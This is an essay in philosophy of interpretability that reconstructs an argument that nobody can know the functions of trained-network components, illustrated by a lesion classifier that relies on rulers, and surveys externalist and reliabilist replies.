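# The Epistemic Argument Against Functionalist Explanations of AI Systems, and the Externalist Replies

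## Trained networks, functions and the two questions "what for" and "why"

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large collection of numbers, its weights, which a training procedure has adjusted to fit data. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies how trained networks work, often explain what a network does by saying what its parts are for. They say, for example, that a unit in an image classifier detects edges, or that a group of units in a language model copies names from earlier in the text. A functionalist explanation is one that cites the function of one or more parts. According to the Epistemic Argument, these explanations do not give anybody knowledge of why a model behaves as it does, mainly because nobody is in a position to know which function a part has. Externalist replies appeal to facts outside the present network, above all to the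 causal history that produced it.

"What is this part for?" is a question about a component, while "Why did the model give this output?" is about an event. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes a scientific explanation as an answer to a "why" question. A functionalist explanation answers that question by citing what a part is for, as in "the model labelled the picture 'dog' because a unit whose job is to detect floppy ears became active." This is knowledge, rather than just a plausible story, only if somebody can know what the unit's job is. That is rarely a problem with a machine that people designed part by part, but trained networks are not made that way.

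### How a network gets its weights

An image classifier takes in the brightness of each pixel as a list of numbers and outputs a score for each possible label. Layers of units compute these scores. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the products, and applies a simple fixed rule to the sum, such as replacing a negative sum with zero. The result is the unit's activation on that input, and it goes to the units in the next layer. People say that a unit "fires" when its activation is high.

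At the start the weights are random and the scores are worthless. Training then repeats one cycle many thousands of times. The computer runs a small batch of labelled examples through the network and calculates the loss, a single number that measures how far the scores are from the correct labels. Calculus gives, for every weight, the rate at which the loss would change if that weight rose slightly; the full list of these rates is the gradient. Each weight then takes a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

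new weight = old weight − η × ∂L/∂w

Here L is the loss, ∂L/∂w is the gradient's entry for the weight w, and η is a small number that sets the step size. This procedure is called gradient descent, or stochastic gradient descent when the batches are random samples of the data. *Machine Learning models as Mathematics* describes it as fitting a mathematical function to a data set, which is accurate and complete.

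No step in the training cycle specifies what any unit should do. Engineers choose the data, the loss and the general layout of the layers. The layout settles some broad matters, such as that each early unit receives only a small patch of the image, but whether a given unit ends up responding to edges, fur or rulers depends on many small training steps. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that networks are grown, not built. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, draw the contrast with an aeroplane, whose designers gave the wings and wheels their roles before anyone built them. Optimisation shapes a network as a whole and doesn't produce a description of what each neuron does.

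Anyone with access to a network's weights can read every one, compute every activation exactly, and repeat any experiment perfectly, whereas a biologist may lack the instruments to measure what goes on in a cell. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call it a paradox that the system as a whole is so poorly understood despite such complete knowledge at the lowest level. Better measurement of the finished network is therefore unlikely to remedy the ignorance that the Epistemic Argument relies on.

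### Components, activations and ablation

*Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro, 2026) defines a component as anything in the network that receives a signal, processes it and outputs an activation, from a single neuron to a whole layer. The word can also usefully cover any other part that an explanation may cite. Single units are often awkward to cite because many of them respond to several unrelated things. Many researchers therefore suppose that networks encode information in directions in activation space, according to *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025). A direction is a fixed pattern of activity across many units, and its strength on a given input is one number, like the activation of a single unit. Researchers often call such a direction a feature. A circuit is a group of connected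 components that together produce some behaviour.

The simplest way to study a component is to observe what it responds to. Dreyer and colleagues, for example, collect the images that activate a neuron most and look for what they have in common. But a component can respond reliably to something without doing anything useful with it. Some neurons respond to one output class and little else, and they once seemed a promising starting point for interpretation. According to *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of studying how networks change during training, later work showed that this selectivity was left over from early training.

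Researchers therefore also intervene through ablation, which means switching a component off and seeing what changes. Cirillo and colleagues list three common forms. Zero ablation replaces the component's activation with zero, mean ablation replaces it with its average over a data set, and interchange ablation replaces it with the same component's activation on a different input. They demonstrate interchange ablation on a network that classifies sounds. The network correctly labelled one recording as a vacuum cleaner and another as rain. The researchers then ran the rain recording again, but replaced the activation of one early module with its activation from the vacuum cleaner run. The score for "vacuum cleaner" rose from 0.002 to 7.753, and the network's answer changed to "vacuum cleaner". Overwriting either of the next two modules of the same type alone also changed the answer.

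This is good evidence that those modules make a difference to the answer, and Williams and colleagues note that researchers often infer a component's role from such experiments. The experiments examine the network after training. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) observes that mechanistic interpretability has generally put describing the mechanisms in trained networks ahead of explaining how and why they form. So the method researchers use most yields facts about present causes, and whether these are also facts about function is a separate question.

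### Three senses of "function"

In mathematics, a function is a rule that assigns an output to each input. A trained network is a function in this sense, and so is each of its units. Nobody doubts that people can know these functions, since they can write them down and compute them. But these functions are limited as explanations. Many different procedures can produce the same outputs from the same inputs, so a model's success at a task does not show how it carries the task out. Williams and colleagues give this as a common motive for looking inside models. A mathematical function also cannot go wrong, because whatever number a unit puts out is the number its formula gives for that input.

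A component's causal-role function is what it currently contributes to some capacity of the whole system. The heart contributes to blood circulation by pumping, and to a doctor's ability to diagnose a faulty valve by making a noise. Both are causal roles, and which one counts depends on the capacity an investigator wants to explain. Ablation is well suited to finding such roles.

People also use "function" to mean a purpose, something that a part is supposed to do and may fail to do. A smoke alarm with a flat battery still has the function of warning of fire, so its silence during a fire is a failure. On a pure causal-role view, a part that stops making its usual contribution has simply taken on another role, and *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) treats the lack of any notion of malfunction as the weakness of such views. The standard that a part can fall short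 of might come from a history-based function, meaning whatever selection or training retained the part for doing. It might also come from a deployment function, meaning the part's contribution to the purpose for which people design, deploy or use the whole system.

In ordinary talk, people easily switch between these senses. "This unit computes a function of the pixels", "this unit functions as an edge detector" and "the function of this unit is to detect edges" are different claims, though they sound alike. Arithmetic is enough to establish the first, the second takes experiments, and people disagree about what would establish the third.

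Functionalism about the mind is a different thesis from the claim that functional explanations explain. It holds that what makes a state a pain or a belief is its role in the whole system, whatever the system is made of. The claim about explanation covers hearts and carburettors as well as minds. A philosopher who thinks that pain is just a particular kind of brain activity can still explain circulation by the function of the heart, and a functionalist about the mind can doubt that anyone has found out what the units of a network are for.

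Philosophers apply the word "externalist" to three separate views. Externalism about function is the view that what a component is for depends on facts outside the present system, such as its training history. Externalism about content is the view that what a state or an output is about depends on facts outside the system, so two identical systems in different surroundings could represent different things. Externalism about knowledge is the view that a belief can be knowledge because a reliable process produced it, even if the believer cannot show that the process is reliable. *Beyond Transparency* (Durán, 2026) proposes an account of this type for algorithms. Accepting one of these views does not commit anyone to the others. For example, a training history could fix what a unit is for even if nobody could know what that is.

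### A ruler beside a mole

Suppose engineers use 10,000 photographs to train a classifier to tell malignant skin lesions from benign ones. In some of the photographs, a ruler lies next to the lesion.

| | Ruler | No ruler | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malignant | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Benign | 450 | 8,550 | 9,000 |
| Total | 1,350 | 8,650 | 10,000 |

Two thirds of the images with a ruler are malignant (900 of 1,350), compared with one in ten of all images. The crude rule "malignant if and only if there is a ruler" correctly classifies 900 malignant images and 8,550 benign ones, or 94.5% of the total. It finds nine in ten cancers without using any pixels of the lesion. Always answering "benign" is right 90% of the time but misses every cancer.

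After training, the classifier contains a hidden unit, U, that fires when a ruler is present and raises the malignancy score. To see how gradient descent could produce this, suppose that early in training the classifier gives every image a 0.1 probability of malignancy, and that U already happens to have an activation of 1 on the ruler images and 0 on the others. Let v be the weight that carries U's activation to the malignancy score. Under the standard loss for this kind of task, each malignant ruler image pushes v up in proportion to the error, 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, and each benign ruler image pushes it down in proportion to 0.1. The 900 malignant images give a total upward push of 900 × 0.9 = 810 and the 450 benign ones a total downward push of 450 × 0.1 = 45, so v rises. As it rises, the upward pushes shrink and the downward ones grow. If the ruler were the only evidence available, they would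 balance at a probability of two thirds, where each total is 300. The benign images therefore help to set the final value of v, even though they only ever push it down.

The example is simplified but plausible. As Attia and Mukherjee (2026) explain in *CAMEO*, clinicians measure the lesions that worry them, so rulers correlate with malignancy for reasons unrelated to how a lesion looks. In *Interpretations are Useful*, Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019) examined a public collection of 21,654 skin images, 2,282 of them malignant. By what they call a very rough count, 13% of the cancerous images and 5% of the benign ones contained some sort of measure. On those figures, fewer than a quarter of the images with rulers are malignant, so labelling an image malignant only when it contains a ruler would be less accurate than always answering "benign". The networks they trained still learned to exploit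 rulers, which shows that training can build in a cue that isn't good enough to use alone.

The effect also occurs in a commercial product. Winkler, Sies and colleagues (2021), in *Association between different scale bars in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance*, digitally added scale bars of six designs to images of 107 harmless moles and 23 melanomas. Without a scale bar, a market-approved network correctly classified 87.9% of the harmless moles as benign. With four of the designs, that figure fell to between 0% and 43.9%, and in the worst case the network classified every harmless mole as malignant. The share of melanomas it detected did not change significantly.

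U has a real counterpart. In a melanoma classifier, Dreyer and colleagues found a neuron, number 403, that encodes a measurement scale bar. The network relied on scale bars slightly more for "melanoma" than for its other label. They removed 40 of the 512 neurons in that layer, all tied to artefacts such as rulers, plasters and reddened skin. The network remained highly sensitive to artefacts pasted into new images, and only retraining removed most of this sensitivity. Real networks may well carry the same information along several routes, which is one reason to start with an invented unit.

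When the classifier is shown one of the 450 benign lesions with a ruler beside it, U fires, the malignancy score rises, and the classifier returns "malignant". U has succeeded if its job is to detect rulers, but failed if its job is to indicate malignancy. A hospital that bought the classifier to examine lesions might reasonably reply that U has no proper job there. Ablating U would not settle the matter, because everyone in the dispute expects that to lower the score on this image. On one account of the mistake, a sound ruler detector fed a bad inference, and on another, a malignancy detector gave a false alarm. Until something settles which account is right, it is hard to see how someone who offers either could know why the classifier called that lesion malignant.

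## The argument, premise by premise

The puzzle about U matters because explaining models by the functions of their parts is a research programme with philosophical defenders. *Explaining AI through Mechanistic Interpretability* argues that AI researchers should use discovery strategies from the life sciences to uncover the functional organisation of complex systems, because goals such as safety depend on this understanding. Rabiza similarly holds that explaining an opaque network means finding its functionally relevant components, such as neurons, layers or circuits, and understanding their roles. The Epistemic Argument challenges the assumption that people can know what these components are for.

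No published work appears to use this name for the argument. The version below is a reconstruction from Clint Hurshman's article *Do opaque algorithms have functions?* (2024), as *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* reports it, and from *The Problem of Other AI Minds* by Babic and Wilson (2026). "Knowledge-why" means knowing that a certain fact is the reason something happened, rather than having a true or plausible guess.

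1. A functionalist explanation gives knowledge-why only to someone who knows the function of the component it cites.
2. Either the makers' beliefs about the component or the network's present structure and behaviour fix that function.
3. The makers of a trained network had no such beliefs.
4. Present structure and behaviour fit several incompatible functions equally well.
5. Someone whose evidence fits several incompatible functions equally well does not know which is right.

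Therefore, functionalist explanations of trained networks do not give knowledge-why.

### How the conclusion follows

If the makers had no beliefs about a component, their beliefs cannot fix its function. That leaves the network's present structure and behaviour (premise 2), which fit several incompatible functions (premise 4). Someone with only that evidence does not know which function is right (premise 5), so an explanation that cites the function gives them no knowledge-why (premise 1).

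There is a small gap between premises 4 and 5. Premise 4 is about facts about the network, while premise 5 is about a person's evidence, which might include other things, such as a log of the training run. A defender of the argument can reply that if present facts alone fix the function, the log is relevant only if it reveals something about the present network. Anyone who has the weights can already inspect that network directly, so the log adds nothing. This reply depends on premise 2, because it fails if the training history itself helps to fix the function.

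### The argument applied to U

Suppose someone explains the mistake about the benign lesion by saying, "The classifier labelled it 'malignant' because U, whose job is to detect rulers, fired." By premise 1, this person knows why the classifier produced that label only if they know that detecting rulers is U's job. The engineers never considered U, so they did not settle what it is for. That leaves U's present behaviour. It fires on all 1,350 images with a ruler and on no others, and it raises the malignancy score.

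The error counts seem to favour the view that U is a ruler detector. In that role it makes no mistakes on the 10,000 images, whereas as an indicator of malignancy it makes 550, because it fires on 450 benign lesions and fails to fire on 100 malignant ones. However, a part can perform its function badly. A kitchen smoke alarm may go off for burnt toast far more often than for fires, and its function is still to warn of fires. The manufacturer's intention determines the alarm's function, however often toast sets it off, but nobody had such an intention about U. A defender of premise 4 therefore has to hold that error counts are not decisive even when no intention overrides them.

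U's job might also be to indicate that a clinician was worried, since clinicians put rulers beside lesions that worry them. The candidates are incompatible because, as with the benign lesion, U can do its job under one and fail under another. Someone who knows every weight and activation still has to choose between them. If nothing in that evidence favours one over the others, the person does not know U's job, and their explanation is at best a lucky guess.

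Even if the argument is sound, someone can still know that U had an activation of 1, that a positive weight carried this to the malignancy score, and that the score would have been lower without that activation. The argument does not apply to the explanation "The classifier answered 'malignant' because U was active and pushed the score up", because this doesn't mention what U is for. The argument also doesn't show that the functionalist explanation is false, since U may really be a ruler detector.

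### What the makers did not believe

Premises 2 and 3 draw on an old idea about artefacts. According to Eaton (2020), in *Artifacts and Their Functions*, people typically think that an artefact's function depends on its maker's intentions. Engineers assume that the things they design and the components of those things have functions, as Kroes (2010) observes in *Theories of Technical Functions*. These two ideas fit together well in an ordinary machine such as a pump, whose designer puts in a valve believing that it will stop water from flowing back and intending it to do so.

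*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* reports Hurshman's argument that this link is missing in opaque neural networks. The engineers lack the necessary beliefs about how the network works at the level of its components, so the components lack functions that derive from intentions. To intend a part to do something, a designer needs at least some idea of the part and of what it could do. Nobody had any idea of U before training, so nobody intended U to detect rulers or anything else.

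This claim is about which functions components have, not directly about what people know. It also covers only functions that derive from intentions, so a critic could accept all of it and still argue that U got its function in some other way. Hurshman's point therefore supports premise 3, but premise 2 needs a separate defence.

Premise 3 is hard to dispute for a unit like U, but it has limits. Engineers do have some expectations about a network's broad layout, for example that early units will use local detail. People may also form beliefs about a component after training and act on them. When Dreyer and colleagues removed 40 neurons tied to artefacts from their melanoma classifier, they had definite beliefs about what those neurons encoded. If they had instead kept a neuron because it encoded scale bars, perhaps to warn users about images that contain them, that neuron would have had a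 job much as a valve does. Premise 3 is safest for components that training produced and nobody has since singled out, which are nearly all the components of a large model.

Premise 2 is more vulnerable. Eaton argues that neither makers' intentions nor current uses or capacities can account for an artefact's function. She proposes that the function depends on the artefact's history, extending an account that the philosopher Ruth Millikan and others developed for biology. If she is right, both options in premise 2 are wrong. But she is writing about artefacts in general, and it remains open whether training a network is enough like the histories that give tools or organs their functions.

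### No function to know, or a function out of reach

The argument has two versions, and they come from two readings of premise 4.

On the stronger reading, all the facts about the network's present structure and behaviour together do not determine which function a component has. If nothing else could determine it, the component has no definite function. U is then neither for detecting rulers nor for indicating malignancy. Nobody can know that a component has a function it does not have, so the conclusion follows by premise 1. The no-function version therefore needs premises 1 to 4 but not premise 5.

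*What Is It That You Don't Understand?*, a 2026 paper on black-box algorithms that draws on Ludwig Wittgenstein, comes close to this version in its treatment of language. It holds that the rule by which a language model applies a word "exists only through usage", so studying cases of use, or how a phrase fits into the language, will not reveal a further rule behind the use. Extending this claim from words to units and circuits would take another argument. Still, it shows how somebody could give up on finding a component's "real" function without thinking that anything is hidden.

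The weaker reading of premise 4 concerns the evidence that people can get. On this reading, U has one definite function, but the available evidence fits others equally well. Premise 5 is now essential, because the only question is whether anyone's evidence is good enough to know what that function is. Premises 2 and 3 limit where the evidence could come from, since the makers have nothing to report and investigators have to rely on the network. Someone who holds this version could even drop premise 2 as a claim about what fixes functions, and grant that training gave U its function while insisting that the relevant history is lost or that nobody can make sense of it.

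The out-of-reach version, on which functions exist but can never be known, is harder to defend for a neural network than for a brain. If present facts fix U's function, and anyone can read those facts off the weights, it is not obvious what prevents us from knowing the function. There may be too many facts for anyone to work through, but then the obstacle is complexity. Philosophers may not yet have found the right principle for inferring functions from present facts, but then better philosophy could remove the ignorance. Or the function may depend on something outside the present network, in which case premise 2 is false as it stands. A sceptic who defends this version without relying on complexity therefore has some reason to become an externalist about function.

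### Babic and Wilson on AI consciousness

Babic and Wilson are similarly pessimistic about a different question. They ask whether people are in a position to establish, with good warrant, whether an AI system is conscious, and they answer "probably not". They confine the claim to statistical learning models like today's and their likely descendants in the near to medium term. They start from the traditional problem of other minds. Each person can introspect only their own consciousness, so they need an indirect way to establish that anyone else is conscious. Babic and Wilson examine arguments from analogy, inference to the best explanation, variations on the Turing test, and theories of consciousness. They argue that even if these work for other people and some animals, they are unlikely to work for AI.

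Babic and Wilson's discussion of analogy overlaps with the Epistemic Argument. Someone might argue that an AI system is conscious because its functional architecture, meaning the way its internal parts divide up the work, resembles that of a conscious animal. This argument requires knowing the system's functional architecture, and Babic and Wilson deny that current methods of explaining AI supply such knowledge. One family of methods looks for the smallest change to the input that would have changed the output. In their example, a college's AI system rejects Henry, who has a grade average of 3.7 and a test score of 1200. It would have admitted him with a test score of 1400, with a grade average of 3.9, or with 1300 and 3.8. There are endless such combinations, and they show where the boundary between admission and rejection lies, but not what inside the system put it there. Babic and Wilson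 conclude that any pattern of inputs and outputs is compatible with indefinitely many mutually incompatible functional architectures.

All the figures in the example fit the rule that the college admits a student if the grade average plus a thousandth of the test score is at least 5.1. Henry's total is 4.9. One system might add up each student's total and compare it with 5.1. Another might use each student's grade average to work out a personal pass mark for the test, which for Henry is 1400, and compare the student's test score with that. The two systems make the same decision about every possible student, even though one has a part that measures overall merit and the other has a part that sets pass marks.

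The other family of methods fits a simple model, called a surrogate, to the outputs of the complex one. Babic and Wilson argue that a surrogate for the whole system is either inaccurate or as opaque as the original, while a surrogate that matches the original only in Henry's case is a different model. They compare this to explaining why a student, Alice, is late for class by saying that her absence is consistent with her having slept in. Her absence is also consistent with her being stuck in traffic, and neither observation helps identify the actual cause.

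Babic and Wilson's argument shares two premises with the Epistemic Argument: that the evidence fits several incompatible accounts of how the system is organised (premise 4), and that an account that merely fits the evidence does not amount to knowledge (premise 5). It does not need premises 1 to 3, because it requires no view about what fixes a component's function and would still work even if engineers had believed something about each unit.

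Babic and Wilson's version of premise 4 is also weaker because it concerns inputs and outputs, and researchers who look inside two systems that behave alike can often tell them apart. In the college example, a researcher could change only the test score and see that the part that adds up a total responds while the part that sets a pass mark does not. Babic and Wilson do not discuss experiments of this kind in this part of their paper, such as Cirillo and colleagues' replacement of one module's activation with another. For the Epistemic Argument to work, several functions must remain equally good candidates even after researchers have done every such experiment. The case of U is meant to meet this condition, since the parties already agree about every activation and weight.

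Babic and Wilson also say that failing to show that a system is conscious would not show that it isn't, partly because the system might be conscious and able to tell by introspection, which would outweigh any indirect evidence to the contrary. Similarly, failing to discover U's function does not show that U has none. But U has no equivalent of introspection. The closest thing would be a designer who remembered what U was for, and premise 3 rules that out. The conclusion that a unit has no function is therefore easier to take seriously than the conclusion that a system is not conscious.

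Their treatment of inference to the best explanation bears on what "fit equally well" should mean. If evidence fits a hypothesis whenever it is consistent with it, premise 4 is easy to establish, but premise 5 is implausible. A driver who parked outside the house an hour ago can ordinarily know where her car is, even though what she remembers is consistent with a thief having taken it since. Premise 5 is plausible only if "fit equally well" means that the evidence supports the hypotheses equally after accounting for simplicity and agreement with the rest of science, which makes premise 4 much harder to establish.

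Babic and Wilson themselves apply the more demanding standard. Chatbots sometimes say they are conscious when asked, which is consistent with their being conscious. Babic and Wilson still prefer the explanation that chatbots mimic human dialogue because of their design and training, since it accounts for the answers without assuming anything extra. Researchers who study networks could reject contrived rival explanations for the same reason. It is less clear that this helps with U, because the accounts of U predict exactly the same activations and neither is obviously simpler.

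### Complexity, and Kripke on names

*Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, a 2024 paper on AI in mathematics, states that nobody can survey all the factors that govern a trained neural network's behaviour, even though the training procedure is transparent and students routinely program it as an exercise. *On Humphreys opacity reverse engineering and social externalities of LLMs* (2026) likewise states that neither users nor engineers of large language models can at present survey, in real time, the steps that lead to an output.

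The Epistemic Argument differs from the objection about complexity, because each problem can arise without the other. If engineers shrank the lesion classifier until a patient person could work through every multiplication on paper, it would no longer be too complex to follow, but the dispute about whether U is a ruler detector or a malignancy indicator would remain. Conversely, no human could follow all the billions of transistors in a modern computer processor at work, but its designers can still say what each block of the chip is for. Better software and faster computers may well reduce the problem of complexity, but they would help with U only if they uncovered evidence that bears on its function.

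Babic and Wilson rely on complexity as well as underdetermination. They argue that even a network with a few dozen parameters is opaque, partly because its inputs pass through many combinations of weights. They add that any account of how the network works is unstable because the weights keep changing. But the weights change only during initial or further training, so this doesn't prevent researchers from explaining an output from a finished model with fixed weights, which is the usual case in interpretability research.

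Philosophers already use "epistemic argument" for an unrelated argument about names in Saul Kripke's *Naming and Necessity* (1980). Kripke argued against the view that a name means the same as some description of its bearer. If "Aristotle" meant "the teacher of Alexander the Great", anyone who understood the name could know without historical research that Aristotle, if he existed, taught Alexander. But people can know this only from historical evidence, so the name does not have that meaning.

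Kripke proposed that a name reaches its bearer through a chain of speakers that may go back to an event such as a baptism, which makes reference depend on facts outside the speaker's mind. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) draws on this theory, among other externalist ones, to explain what AI outputs are about. Premise 4 is related to Kripke's puzzle about rules. As *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) describes the puzzle, a person's past sums fit both addition and a deviant rule that matches addition except that it gives 5 whenever either number is 57 or more.

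### Which replies deny which premises

Someone who denies **premise 1** holds that a person can know why a model did something without knowing what any component is for. It might be enough to know which activations made the difference. An explanation could also cite what an output is about. On the externalist approach to content in *Making AI Intelligible*, what an output is about would not depend on the function of a unit like U. This second reply avoids premise 1 without denying it, since it offers knowledge-why through an explanation that is not functionalist in the relevant sense.

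Externalists about function deny **premise 2**. In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Butlin takes up the idea from the philosophy of biology that histories of learning or selection ground functions. On this view, U's function could come from whatever training retained U for doing, even if no engineer knew about it. That would defeat the no-function version of the argument, but the out-of-reach version would survive unless people could also find out the relevant history. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* defends a proposal based on deployment functions, on which premise 2 is false because the purpose of the whole system can give a component a function even if nobody has any beliefs about that component. Both replies are compatible with **premise 3**, which few people have reason to reject outright.

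There are two ways to deny **premise 4**. One is to argue that structure and behaviour do single out one function. *Kripke on functionalism and automata*, for example, argues that Kripke's criticism fails against the usual account of how physical systems compute functions. The other is to say that a function is just a present causal role. U then has both the role of responding to rulers and the role of raising the malignancy score, and the two are compatible. On this view, however, neither role by itself makes U's response to the benign lesion a mistake.

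Externalism about knowledge, of the kind Durán proposes for algorithms, is a reason to deny **premise 5**. If a similar account holds for functions, a researcher whose method reliably identifies the right function could know what U is for, even if the evidence she can cite fits a rival function equally well. But checking that the method is reliable would require components whose functions were already known.

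## What it takes to know why a model did something

According to Premise 5, someone whose evidence fits several incompatible functions equally well doesn't know which one is correct. Externalists about knowledge have a reason to reject this, though it sounds like common sense. Others don't dispute the premise but ask why anyone needs to know functions at all.

### True explanations and lucky ones

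Knowing why something happened takes more than having a true explanation, because people can hit on the truth by luck. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Luck*, a dealer asks a card player to name the top card of a shuffled 32-card pack. The player says the jack of hearts because he likes jacks, and he is right, but he didn't know what the card was.

Suppose a researcher has three candidate functions for U: detecting rulers, indicating malignancy, and indicating that a clinician was worried. She picks one by rolling a die. If U is a ruler detector and the die lands on that option, her explanation of the classifier's mistake is entirely true. She still doesn't know why the classifier called the benign lesion malignant, because another roll would probably have given her a false explanation.

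Good reasons do not always remove this kind of luck. Until Edmund Gettier published counterexamples in 1963, most philosophers who studied knowledge took it to be justified true belief. In one of his cases, Smith has excellent evidence that Jones owns a Ford. She infers that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona, although she has no idea where Brown is. But Jones has sold the car, and Brown happens to be in Barcelona. Smith's belief is justified and true, but almost everyone who considers the case denies that it is knowledge.

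A similar case can arise with the lesion classifier. Suppose that U does have the function of detecting rulers. A researcher, Maya, finds 40 units whose most activating images all show rulers. She picks one at random, which happens to be U, and concludes that its function is to detect rulers. But the clinicians who measured these lesions also drew on the skin with a pen, and 36 of the 40 units have the function of detecting pen marks. Maya's belief is true and she has a reasonable basis for it, but the same procedure would have misled her about most of the other units.

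Many philosophers would say that Maya's belief is not safe. Under the safety condition, a belief is knowledge only if it could not easily have been false. A strong version requires the belief to be true in all the closest possible situations in which the person holds it, while a weaker version requires this only in the overwhelming majority of nearby situations. In Maya's case, the condition has to cover beliefs about other units as well. If U's weights fix its function, her belief about U could not easily have been false, but the same method could easily have given her a false belief about a different unit.

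A belief can probably be safe and still fall short of knowledge because of luck. The holder of a lottery ticket is almost certain to lose, so the belief that the ticket will lose passes the weaker test of safety, but many philosophers deny that anyone knows this before the draw. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports another counterexample, from Avram Hiller and Ram Neta. Smith infers that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown will not win a Grammy. She knows nothing about Brown, who has no musical talent. Her belief could not easily have been false, but given her evidence, she is right by luck. These cases do not show that an unsafe belief can be knowledge, so a sceptic about functions can accept them.

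Safety supports premise 5 when a person's evidence favours no candidate and nothing else guides her choice. Her choice is then no better than a roll of the die, so her belief is unsafe. But something other than the evidence she can cite might guide her correctly.

### Reliability without deciding evidence

A father may be able to tell his identical twins apart at a glance without being able to name any difference between them. Any reason he could give for thinking one of them is Tom would apply equally well to the other. Still, it would be odd to deny that he knows which twin he is looking at.

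Process reliabilism is the best-known form of externalism about knowledge and justification. It holds that a belief is justified if the process that produced it tends to produce true beliefs, whether or not the believer can show this. The view is attractive partly because it ties justification to truth. Internalists hold that justification depends only on states within the believer, such as experiences and memories. A deceiving demon could give someone all those states and make nearly all her beliefs false, so on their view a justified belief is not guaranteed to be likely to be true.

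Reliability alone does not solve Gettier's problem. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case from William Harper in which Smith has a reliably formed belief that Jones owns a Ford. At noon a bomb destroys Jones's car, and at the same moment Jones wins another Ford in a lottery. An hour later Smith's belief is still true, but only by luck. A reliabilist who wants to defend knowledge of functions therefore needs both a reliable method and the absence of this kind of luck.

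Suppose a labelling program examines finished networks and describes every unit with U's pattern of activations and weights as a ruler detector. Of 100 such units, 95 are for detecting rulers and five are for indicating malignancy, because they came about differently. Everything the program inspects about any one unit fits both functions, but its label is right 95 times in 100. If that is reliable enough, someone who trusts the program about U has a justified belief and may have knowledge. Premise 5 would then be false as it stands.

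If researchers knew the figure of 95 in 100, they would have ordinary evidence that U is a ruler detector, and premise 4 would be the one in doubt. The externalist's distinctive claim is about people who don't know the figure. They are like the ticket holder, but with a much higher chance of being wrong. Anyone who denies that the ticket holder knows should also deny that these people know U isn't one of the five exceptions.

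The program also differs from the father, whose eyes respond to some real difference between the twins' faces even though he can't describe it. If the 95 units and the other five are alike in every present respect, the program has no difference to respond to, and it is right so often only because one kind of unit is common. To tell the units apart as the father tells the twins apart, a method would have to examine something outside the finished network, such as the training history. Externalism about knowledge therefore gives a much better reply when present facts single out a function, or when it is combined with externalism about function and some access to the relevant history.

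In any case, the reply leaves the no-function version of the Epistemic Argument standing, since that version does not use premise 5.

### Computational reliabilism

Durán applies reliabilism to algorithms in detail. On his account, a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if and only if a reliable algorithmic system generated it. A reliable system is one whose outputs are true, or scientifically valid, most of the time. He treats reliability as a propensity, meaning that the system would usually give true outputs over an appropriate range of cases, not only that it has done so in the past. He speaks of systems because reliability depends on the people and practices around a program as well as on its code.

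Since nobody can identify a propensity just by inspecting a program, Durán looks for indicators of it. Some are technical, such as how developers collect data, choose an architecture and compare outputs with independent measurements. Others are the past successes and failures of a technique. He cites Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients overdoses, as a case where the indicators were evidence against the propensity. Its makers had not tested the software thoroughly, its error messages were cryptic, and it had no backup mechanism to stop a software fault from causing harm.

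Other indicators concern a system's connection to established science. One of Durán's main examples is BenevolentAI, a system that searched biomedical data and proposed baricitinib, an arthritis drug, as a treatment for COVID-19. It drew on existing knowledge about genes, diseases and drugs. Durán argues that a version without this knowledge built in would have given its users less justification for believing the same answer. He also counts scrutiny by other scientists as an indicator. After the announcement, a researcher warned that the drug could weaken some patients' defences against other viruses, and the debate that followed helped settle when people could rely on the system.

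No single indicator settles whether a system is reliable, and a system can be reliable in one place but not in another. According to Durán, IBM's Watson for Oncology did well in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its outputs matched the judgement of local clinicians. Durán doesn't say how to weigh indicators that conflict. This is a serious gap, because two people could agree on every indicator and still disagree about whether a system is reliable.

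Durán argues that transparency, or showing how an algorithm computes its output, does not justify belief in that output, because it would be circular to justify an output by citing the functions that computed it. His example is a network that Wu and Zhang trained in 2016 on about 1,850 identity photographs to tell criminals from non-criminals. It scored 0.954 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When Wu and Zhang assigned the labels at random and retrained it, its accuracy dropped to 48%, which they took as evidence that overfitting had not produced the original result. They still had no justification for believing that someone is a criminal because of his face, since criminality is a social and legal category and nothing in the study of crime supported the inference. Durán argues that looking inside the network would not have provided that justification.

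The charge of circularity seems too strong. An inspector who opens a petrol pump to check its meter judges the reading by the mechanism that produced it. This is not circular, because she knows independently how a good meter works. Similarly, a dermatologist who learns that the lesion classifier relies on rulers has good reason to doubt some of its classifications. Durán acknowledges in a note that a defender of explanation methods could say something similar about the faces. The example does support the weaker conclusion that a full account of a computation does not by itself make the result credible.

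Computational reliabilism concerns trust in outputs. A hospital could have excellent grounds for trusting a classifier's labels without anyone knowing what its units are for, so applying the theory to the lesion classifier does not affect premise 5. But one could also apply it to the labelling program, whose outputs are sentences such as "U detects rulers". By Durán's definition, a person would be justified in believing that sentence if the labelling program were reliable. Durán does not make this extension himself, but his definition does not rule it out. The difficulty is finding indicators of the program's reliability. Doctors can compare a diagnosis with a biopsy, but it is not clear what could provide a similar check on a claim about U's function.

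### Whether reliability and faithfulness add up

In a machine learning conference paper, *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, Oh and Jin (2026) argue that a reliable model and a faithful explanation of it are not enough to justify a claim about the world. They are writing about scientists who train a network to predict some phenomenon, explain the network, and conclude that the phenomenon works in the same way. A model is reliable if its predictions match what happens, and an explanation is faithful if it matches the model. Both conditions can be met even if the model's way of reaching its predictions differs from the process that produces the phenomenon. Because the argument concerns claims about the world, it is less of an obstacle to the extension than it might seem.

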